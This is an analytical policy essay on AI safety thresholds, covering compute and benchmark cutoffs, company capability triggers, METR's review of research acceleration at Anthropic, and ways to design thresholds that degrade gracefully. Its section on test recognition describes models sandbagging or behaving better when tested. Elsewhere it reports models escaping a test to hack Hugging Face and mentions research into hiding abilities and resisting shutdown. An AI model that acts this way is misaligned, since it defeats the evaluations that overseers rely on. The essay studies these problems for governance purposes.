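ARC Prize's policy already covers some of this, with named setups, private tasks and a limit of $10,000 per run. But each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. A nonprofit can make an exception for an interesting model, but a regulator who did so would risk a lawsuit from any developer whose model crossed the threshold because of the more expensive run.

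ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average, so luck can affect the result. For a test of n independent tasks, the standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/n). If a model gets 76% on 100 tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 68% to 84%, so its true level could be on either side of the 80% cutoff. With 1,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 73% to 79%, which is entirely below the cutoff. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the rule should count a model as over the cutoff whenever the top of its interval reaches it. That would give developers a reason to pay for longer tests.

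Replacing the test is the hardest part. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their method every six months, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.3% to 99.9% in about that time. So a test could be too hard for every model at one review and too easy for the best ones at the next. The regulator would do better to prepare a successor early and switch once the best models score above a set level, perhaps 90%, while the old test can still distinguish between most of the other models.

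A reference model can help a regulator transfer a cutoff from an old test to a new one. If the old cutoff is 80%, and a model that scores 80% on the old test scores 35% on the new one, the new cutoff is 35%. The regulator would need to keep that model running, with the same setup, for years after its developer stopped selling it. Some models near the cutoff would still move from one side to the other, because a model that matches the reference on the old test's puzzles may be better or worse at what the new test measures.

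## Capability triggers in company safety policies

The leading AI companies avoid some of the problems with numerical cutoffs by describing, in words, the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Under their safety policies, if a model has such an ability, or in some cases if the company can't show that the model lacks it, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards. These descriptions, called *capability triggers*, are more directly tied to the danger than a count of operations or a score on puzzles, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model fits them.

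### From a danger to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a trigger for chemical and biological weapons, because people with little training could use a model's help to cause mass deaths. A model meets the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Staff test the model, for instance by comparing how well people plan a project with and without it. Anthropic then judges whether the results mean that the model meets the threshold. If they do, the company applies safeguards such as *classifiers*, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and extra security against theft of the model.

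Here the proxy M is the test result, which can be a poor measure of the danger for two reasons. First, the result may be wrong about whether the model fits the description. Weapons work, for example, takes practical laboratory skill, which a written test measures poorly. Second, the description itself may not match the danger. Nobody can say exactly how much help is "significant", and a model that mostly helps experts might do more harm than one that helps beginners.

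Companies also describe similar dangers differently. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's trigger is a model that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. OpenAI's highest level includes a "superhuman research-scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how this would differ from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, describes a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model that doubled the pace of progress while people still chose the experiments would probably fit Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's descriptions but not OpenAI's.

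People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the facts are fairly clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity when its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) asked experts whether this meant the models were Critical. One expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain what would. Better tests wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because it was about what the threshold meant.

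### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped them in October 2024, explaining that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company would have to make a positive case that a model was safely short of each threshold. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

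Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 the same month. In one trial, people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4. It activated its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those safeguards.

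Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as having High capability in biology. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from test results and expert assessments.

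These decisions put the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe, which makes a trigger fire earlier. Suppose a test estimates an ability in points, with a standard error of 3 points, and danger begins at 100. A company that must be 90% sure of danger before acting waits until a model scores about 104. A company that must act unless it is 95% sure of safety does so at about 95. If models improve by 15 points a year, the second company acts seven months sooner.

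With a standard error of 10 points, the two scores become about 113 and 84, and the difference grows to almost two years. Poor tests therefore delay a trigger that requires proof of danger and bring forward one that requires proof of safety. A company benefits from better tests if it has to prove safety, but from testing less thoroughly if others have to prove danger.

Requiring safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability causes more false alarms. A biologist with an innocent question may be blocked by a classifier that a less capable model would not have needed. Anthropic could probably accept this for Claude Opus 4 because it could still sell the model. If the trigger had required the company to stop, concluding that it could not rule out the danger would have cost it far more, and it would have had a strong reason to conclude the opposite. The burden of proof therefore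 matters less when the company alone decides how much doubt is acceptable.

### When a model recognises the test

A company that must show a model lacks an ability relies on low test scores. But a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, or behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability gets a low score on the company's test only 10% of the time, and a model without it does so 95% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability drops to about 4%. Now suppose that a model with the ability recognises the test and holds back half the time. It then gets a low score 55% of the time, and a low score reduces the chance that the model has the ability only to about 20%, which is probably too high to rule the ability out.

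Test recognition reduces the value of high scores much less than that of low scores, since a model can hide an ability more easily than fake one. With the same numbers, a high score raises the chance of danger to 79%, compared with 89% if models never hid abilities. Test recognition is therefore most harmful when a company has to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The company should treat that ability as harder to rule out, which makes the trigger fire earlier still.

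In its current policy, Anthropic says it expects to be able to keep arguing that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but can't guarantee this because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Of the four Claude models that Kaplan compared, the one with the best behaviour score was also the most likely to recognise a test. Evidence from ordinary work can help, since a model then has less reason to think it is being tested. For AI research, a company can check whether its own research has sped up.

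### How fast is AI research speeding up?

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability have mostly stopped being informative. The forum user wunan noted that one of the company's *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models, described all of these tests as close to saturation. The card also reported a survey of employees who used AI heavily, whose median estimate was that it doubled their productivity and whose mean estimate was more than triple. wunan didn't believe these estimates, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work.

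In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to analyse how a model with misaligned goals might do harm, and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did much of what the policy would have required without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. This seems a sensible way to handle a borderline case.

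METR (2026) reviewed a broader risk report that Anthropic published that month and judged its evidence inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

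Anthropic now uses a different threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If progress is normally 9-fold a year, threefold from extra compute and threefold from better methods, doubling its speed makes it 81-fold a year rather than 18-fold. The company has to compare the new pace with both the pace it would otherwise have expected and the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much.

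In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

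### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

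The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR included models that Anthropic never released, dating each from when most employees could use it. This matters because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before outsiders hear of it. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

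| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models may lower the figure because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

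METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They guessed roughly that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

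The public can check the figures in the table, which are compatible with almost no acceleration, but not the evidence that led METR to settle on about two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on redacted material, but it could not reveal that material.

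Critics disagreed about how much this matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is a small reason to think they weren't looking for one.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

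Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it probably has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

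The published evidence can't settle whether the ratio has reached the policy's threshold of exactly two, because the measured ratio might be anywhere from one to three. METR's baseline also included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace that the company sustained over at least three generations of models, and against that baseline the ratio could be lower than 1.9.

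A threshold defined by doubling also depends on which quantity doubles. Anthropic's February 2026 wording described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, and in April the company said it meant progress.

In Anthropic's example, compute and better methods each contribute a threefold gain a year. If compute keeps growing at that rate, 81-fold progress in a year requires a 27-fold gain from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast (3³ = 27). Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate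 to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate their own speed-up, which averaged about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is compatible with progress that has only doubled, and it shows that the trigger would have fired much earlier if "twice as fast" had referred to researchers rather than to overall progress.

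Crossing the threshold now has limited consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review if it redacts important parts of a risk report that covers such a model, and METR has just completed a similar review. Anthropic must delay development only in some circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The difference between 1.9 and 2.0 therefore matters less in practice than one would think from the argument about it.

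### Learning or retreat?

Companies have rewritten most of these triggers at least once. The table paraphrases some of the larger changes.

| Change | Before | After | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that could copy itself and adapt without help needed stronger safeguards | The same ability leads to more testing | At the level first considered, the ability didn't justify those safeguards |
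| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion was one of the risks with thresholds | It no longer is | Persuasion doesn't fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Plans for itself, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Weapons threshold based on help to moderately resourced state programmes (2025 wording) | Based on replacing scarce, world-leading specialists | The new wording fits the threat better |
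| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that only kept progress from slowing would count | It doesn't count | A steady pace need not lead to faster progress later |

Any company will describe such changes as learning. A reader can test the description with a few questions:

- Does the reason concern the danger, or what safety costs the company?
- Did the company make the change before a model came near the old threshold, or afterwards?
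- Would an existing model get a different answer under the new wording, and does the company say so?
- If the new wording drops a danger, does another rule cover it?

The October 2024 change does fairly well, because Anthropic's reason for it concerned the danger and the company also added a threshold for AI research. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, having just admitted to finishing one round three days late. This looks worse, but the breach was trivial, and the company reasonably argued that the short interval made teams run tests often instead of improving them.

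OpenAI's changes of April 2025, which ended its tracking of persuasion, are harder to defend. The company had previously set its highest persuasion threshold at a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and such a model seems capable of causing severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI added other research topics, including whether models can hide their abilities or resist shutdown. These are useful but don't cover persuasion.

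OpenAI also said that it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. The exception has some justification, because a second dangerous model may add less danger than the first. But it depends on what competitors do, and a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model less capable.

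The same objection applies to Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Its argument about pausing alone may well be right, but it concerns competition rather than anything the company had learned about its models, and Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The company retreated from a firm promise, though it described the change candidly. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company also said that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, which is a better reason for changing them. In exchange, it promised a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to think they reveal a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

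The new weapons threshold is difficult to compare with the old one. It is clearer about what the model would have to do, and it covers any well-funded team rather than only states. But replacing a leading specialist is probably harder than giving a state programme substantial help, so a model might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in July 2026, a week before the date on which METR's review assessed its models. The change probably didn't affect the result, although the timing invites suspicion, because METR found that progress was speeding up, not just holding steady. Anthropic also had a safety reason for the change, since it wants this threshold to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. An AI that does most of the research could be dangerous even if progress held steady, for example by sabotaging its successors, but the policy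 has a separate threshold for that.

No entry in Anthropic's change log compares an existing model under the old and new wordings. A comparison would take the company little work, and it would matter most for the AI research threshold, which Anthropic says has "proven difficult to operationalize". If the company rewrites that threshold again, it should first say whether the models it had in October 2026 met the July wording.

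## Designing a threshold that fails gradually

A broken escalator still works as a staircase. Engineers call this property *graceful degradation*, and a threshold can have something like it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Most proxies weaken after drafters have made that compromise, so it matters how well the rule still works when they do.

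How gracefully a threshold degrades depends on how fast misclassifications build up as the proxy drifts and how much harm each one does. In the invented example of 200 AI models, drift raised the number of missed dangerous models from 4 to 14. If a missed model is exempt from every safety duty, ten additional dangerous models now have no safeguards. If it is exempt from only a tenth of the duties, the same ten misses do far less harm. Because nobody will fix a threshold that seems to be working, the errors should also be easy to notice.

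### Steps instead of a cliff

*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) restates a distinction from Kolber's earlier article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. A law is *smooth* if a gradual change in conduct gradually changes the legal result. It is *bumpy* if a gradual change in conduct sometimes makes no difference to the result and sometimes makes a dramatic one. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. Either fine can enforce the same precise speed limit, so a precise rule need not be bumpy.

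Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that a misplaced line does less damage in a smooth law. Suppose the right limit is 60 miles per hour but the law says 65. A driver doing 64 escapes a $100 fine under the flat scheme but only a $40 fine under the sliding one. But the sliding scheme undercharges every driver above 65 by $50, while the flat scheme charges them correctly. Smoothness thus replaces a few large errors with many small ones, which is usually better when a line is drifting out of place, since nobody gets a wildly wrong result.

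Steps also discourage bunching. Suppose the duties at a threshold cost a developer $10 million, and keeping a model just under the threshold costs $1 million. Ducking the threshold saves $9 million, so it pays. If the regulator splits the duties into five steps of $2 million, a developer just over one of them still gains $1 million by ducking it. With twenty steps of $0.5 million, ducking one costs twice what it saves. In general, ducking stops paying once

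D / n < d,

where D is the total cost of the duties, n is the number of equal steps and d is the cost of ducking one. Here that takes more than ten steps.

This assumes that developers avoid one step at a time. A developer who finds a way to leave half of a training run out of the count might drop ten steps at once, which would save $5 million. Steps discourage small adjustments near a line but do little to prevent substitution.

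In December 2014 Britain reformed stamp duty, a tax on buying a house, so that the bill rose gradually with the price instead of jumping at thresholds. The tax had been a "slab" system in which the buyer paid a single rate on the entire price, according to *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions* (2014) by the OBR, the country's budget watchdog. At £250,000 the rate was 1% and the buyer owed £2,500. One more pound raised the rate to 3% and the bill to £7,500. In Parallel Parliament's *Stamp Duty Land Tax Debate* (2014), a speaker said that people commonly overpriced the carpets and curtains to bring a house's apparent price below a threshold.

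The new system taxes only the part of the price that falls in each band, so the first pound above £250,000 adds five pence of tax. Overpricing the carpets by £10,000 can still save £500, but it saves as much on a house at £300,000 or £400,000, so buyers no longer have a special reason to aim for £250,000. Cliffs remain common elsewhere. *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in the Internal Revenue Code* finds them in American tax provisions worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which target people on low and moderate incomes.

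Each step has to be wider than the measurement error. Twenty steps spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would each be 12% wide, but the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%. A developer acting in good faith could therefore place its model two steps too low. To make each of the twenty steps 30% wide, the regulator would have to spread them over a 190-fold range.

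Fine steps can also make obligations harder to plan for. The largest American banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends on a score for how much their failure would threaten the financial system. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed reducing the cliffs in this requirement. The requirement would change in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Bankers had complained of "death by one thousand cuts" about steps of that size in an earlier Federal Reserve proposal, as *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility* reported. Their complaint is reasonable, because narrow steps change a bank's requirement almost every time its score changes, whereas wide steps might leave it unchanged for years.

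The same proposal would average some indicators over time instead of measuring them on one date a year. A bank would then gain very little by shrinking for a few days around the measurement date. An AI regulator could do the same for quantities that fluctuate, such as a developer's spending or the computing power a data centre provides to one customer.

A regulator can require more or less testing, but some duties, such as a ban, can't be scaled this way. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* models another way to break up bunching, which is to leave people unsure exactly what the law requires. In the model, this improves incentives for people with very high or very low costs and worsens them for people in between. For AI, it would remove much of the appeal of a numerical threshold, because small developers could no longer be sure that the duties don't apply to them.

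### Room to prepare

Steps reduce the cost of errors near a line. A safety margin gives people time before a model gets there. The regulator sets a warning level, w, below the threshold c, and developers who reach it start preparing the safeguards that they will need at c. The size of the margin depends on how fast the proxy grows and how long the preparation takes:

w = c / r^d,

where r is the factor by which the proxy grows each year and d is the delay in years. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in the compute behind frontier models. If r is 4.5 and safeguards take six months, the warning level for a threshold of 10^26 operations is about 4.7 × 10^25. If they take a year and a half, it drops to roughly 10^25.

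On a scale of points, the regulator multiplies the yearly growth by the delay to get the margin, then subtracts it. Frontier models normally gain 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, so six months' notice requires a margin of about 8 points. If progress doubled in speed, as METR thinks it roughly did at Anthropic, those 8 points would last three months and the safeguards would be three months late. The regulator should therefore size the margin for the fastest growth it considers plausible, since a margin that turns out too wide mostly means that safeguards are ready early.

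A margin can also allow for improvements made after the training compute is counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It suggests a "safety buffer", with oversight starting at a lower threshold. A regulator worried about what models trained with 10^26 operations can do would divide by 30, the largest of those factors, and start oversight at 3.3 × 10^24. The article adds that models anyone can download may need a lower threshold for some duties, because other people can train them further and the developer can't take them back.

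Drift gradually uses up such a margin. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a 30-fold margin is gone in 3.1 years. If it improves sixfold a year, the margin is gone in 1.9 years. Until then, the regulator has a chance to notice the problem, particularly if developers must report something at the warning level. The article also mentions proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold, which could reveal a developer splitting a training run or outsourcing part of it.

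Early warnings fail when progress is sudden. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to nearly 100% in about six weeks in 2026, so a warning level of 60% and a cutoff of 80% would probably have given regulators no more than six weeks' notice. Companies can also design products to stay below the warning level, as Nvidia did with the H20, which fell just short of the band of chips that exporters had to report. This is a good reason to attach only light duties to the warning level, so that companies gain little by avoiding it. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan suggested as an early warning, fits this role well because it would be easy to game as a hard limit.

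### "And" or "or"?

A regulator who distrusts one indicator can add a second, but the effect depends on how the rule combines them. In the invented example, the compute line caught 16 of 20 dangerous models and flagged 12 of 180 harmless ones. Suppose a second indicator does equally well and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose also that drift later cuts the share of dangerous models that the compute line catches from 80% to 20%, and nothing else changes.

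| Rule | Dangerous models missed at first | Missed after compute drifts | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Compute **and** the second indicator | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| Compute **or** the second indicator | 1 | 3 | 23 |

The numbers are rounded. The "or" rule degrades much more gradually because the second indicator keeps working when the first one fails. The differences would be smaller in practice because real indicators tend to be wrong in some of the same cases, since companies with a lot of money also use a lot of compute.

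An "or" rule also costs more to escape than an "and" rule. Suppose a developer would spend $1 million to avoid the compute line and $4 million to avoid the second indicator. It can escape an "and" rule for $1 million by avoiding only the compute line, but escaping an "or" rule means avoiding both, for $5 million.

California's SB 53 joins its conditions with "and", so its heaviest duties apply only to developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. They don't apply to a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing, however much compute it uses, or to a large company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Changing "and" to "or" would not work, because revenue alone would then be enough and the law would cover supermarket chains. The second indicator in an "or" rule has to provide evidence about danger by itself, as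 a test of a model's abilities would.

Joining the conditions with "and" is better when the main worry is false alarms. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added the cost condition because critics expected cheaper compute to push more and more models over the threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $210 million. Once the price fell by more than half, a model would have needed more than 10^26 operations to qualify. The cost condition would then have raised the threshold without an amendment to the law, even if models trained with 10^26 operations were still dangerous.

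Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI company, recommends considering several measures, such as where people use a model and how many people it may affect. Developers can only guess at these measures before release, so the measures would work better as later additions to an "or" rule than as conditions a model must meet before anyone looks at it.

### Lines that move on a schedule

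Drift is more predictable than most kinds of erosion, so a rule can correct for some of it in advance. Suppose the threshold starts at c₀ and the drafters expect algorithmic efficiency to improve g-fold a year. After t years, the rule sets the threshold at

c(t) = c₀ / g^t.

The drafters will probably get g wrong. If they assume 3 and the true figure is 6, the indexed threshold will be too high by a factor of (6/3)^t after t years, or 8 after three years. A fixed threshold would by then be 216 times too high. If they assume 6 and the true figure is 3, the indexed threshold will be 8 times too low after three years, while a fixed one would be 27 times too high. Measured as a ratio, the indexed threshold's error is smaller than the fixed one's as long as the assumed g is more than 1 and less than the square of the true g. If the true g is 3, for example, any assumed value between 1 and 9 gives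 a smaller error than a fixed threshold.

The error still grows exponentially, only more slowly, and in the first example it would reach a factor of 64 after six years, so someone has to check the index against actual models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, would use capability tests to calibrate those thresholds over time, but not as the main trigger, because the tests can't account for every risk. A regulator might choose a reference model, find out each year the least compute anyone had needed to match it, and reset the threshold accordingly.

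*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses another version, which would set the threshold in *effective compute*, for example 10^25 operations "of 2023-level effective compute", much as a sum of money is adjusted for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and the result depends on which performance test one uses. Estimates of g differ so widely that two honest officials could put the same model on different sides of the threshold.

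Banks face drift in the other direction. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), writing for an industry group, argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that fixed numbers in the American formula have raised capital requirements because the economy grew, rather than because the banks became more important to the financial system. The Federal Reserve's proposal would adjust the formula each year for economic growth. National income is far easier to use as an index than algorithmic efficiency, because the figure is published and banks don't control it.

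An indexed compute threshold also has the weakness that it eventually reaches ordinary people. At $3 per chip-hour, a threshold that started at 10^25 operations and fell threefold a year would, after five years, cover training runs costing as little as about $86,000. If it fell sixfold a year, it would cover runs costing as little as about $2,700. A graduate student could exceed that, and officials would be trying to supervise anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend. The formula may still give the correct level of compute at which models become dangerous, but a threshold on training compute would no longer be a practical way to control the danger.

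### Following the frontier

A *relative* threshold avoids forecasts by comparing each model with the others. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator notes the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, covers every new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that a threshold of this kind would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% interval for 2028 is wide, at 7 to 35 models, but the number has no clear upward trend. By contrast, they expect the number above a fixed threshold to keep rising.

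A stable number of models helps a regulator with a fixed staff, and probably helps outside inspectors too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says a threshold should create demand for audits without encouraging auditors to do many of them badly. It uses a 12-month definition of the frontier, acknowledges that any single threshold has problems, and says that a legal version must be able to change.

One unusual training run can move a relative threshold a long way. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold rises to 10^27 and every other developer's models fall below it, though none of them has become safer. A regulator could prevent this by using the median of the five largest runs. Cohere's version would cover models in the upper percentiles on a regularly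 updated set of benchmarks. The number of models covered would then depend on how many weak models are tested. The top 5% of 200 models is 10 models, but if 200 weak ones are added, the top 5% becomes 20.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to developers instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. Legislators without a technical background can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

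A threshold on a company's spending avoids some awkward questions about counting compute, although accountants would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice if a training run fails and restarts, whether to count an experiment that taught the model nothing, and what happens if a covered model discovers a better design that lets its successor stay below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers answers to a few of these questions. It would count repeated computation, abandoned branches of training and the teacher models used in distillation, since leaving them out would let developers hide much of their work. These rules would make a compute threshold harder to game but also harder to apply.

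The main advantage of attaching the duty to the company is that it applies even when a particular model is efficient enough to fall below a threshold like California's, as many Claude models do. It applies whether the company got its results from pretraining, reinforcement learning or many small models working together. The law can also address dangers outside the models, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

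Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to triggers that depend directly on a model's dangerous properties. If finding such a property brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A company that the law already covers has less to lose from looking, and the law could require it to report its findings regularly. This argument is stronger for deciding which companies the law covers than for deciding what they must do, because a covered company that must add expensive safeguards after finding a dangerous ability has the same reason not to look.

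A company could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related firms as one in bankruptcy, employment and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. If the cost of matching today's best models fell to a third each year, a group that needed $1 billion now would need only $37 million in three years, far below the proposed line. Someone who downloads a powerful model and modifies it might need to spend hardly anything.

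Some later proposals also start from the company. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The body would still need to define a frontier developer, so the threshold problem would remain, but the body could perhaps revise its rules faster than a legislature could.

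### Should the line go up or down?

People who agree that a compute threshold must change often disagree about whether it should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the threshold of 10^26 operations as "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that dangerous systems will need less and less compute, which implies that the threshold must fall.

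Both can be right because they are about different targets. A threshold aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. A threshold aimed at the newest systems, whose abilities nobody has yet had time to study, has to rise as those systems get bigger. If efficiency tripled every year, the first threshold would fall to 1/27 of its starting level in three years. If the largest models grew 4.5-fold a year, the second would rise to 91 times its starting level over the same period. Thresholds that started out equal would then differ by a factor of about 2,500, so no single number can work for both targets for long.

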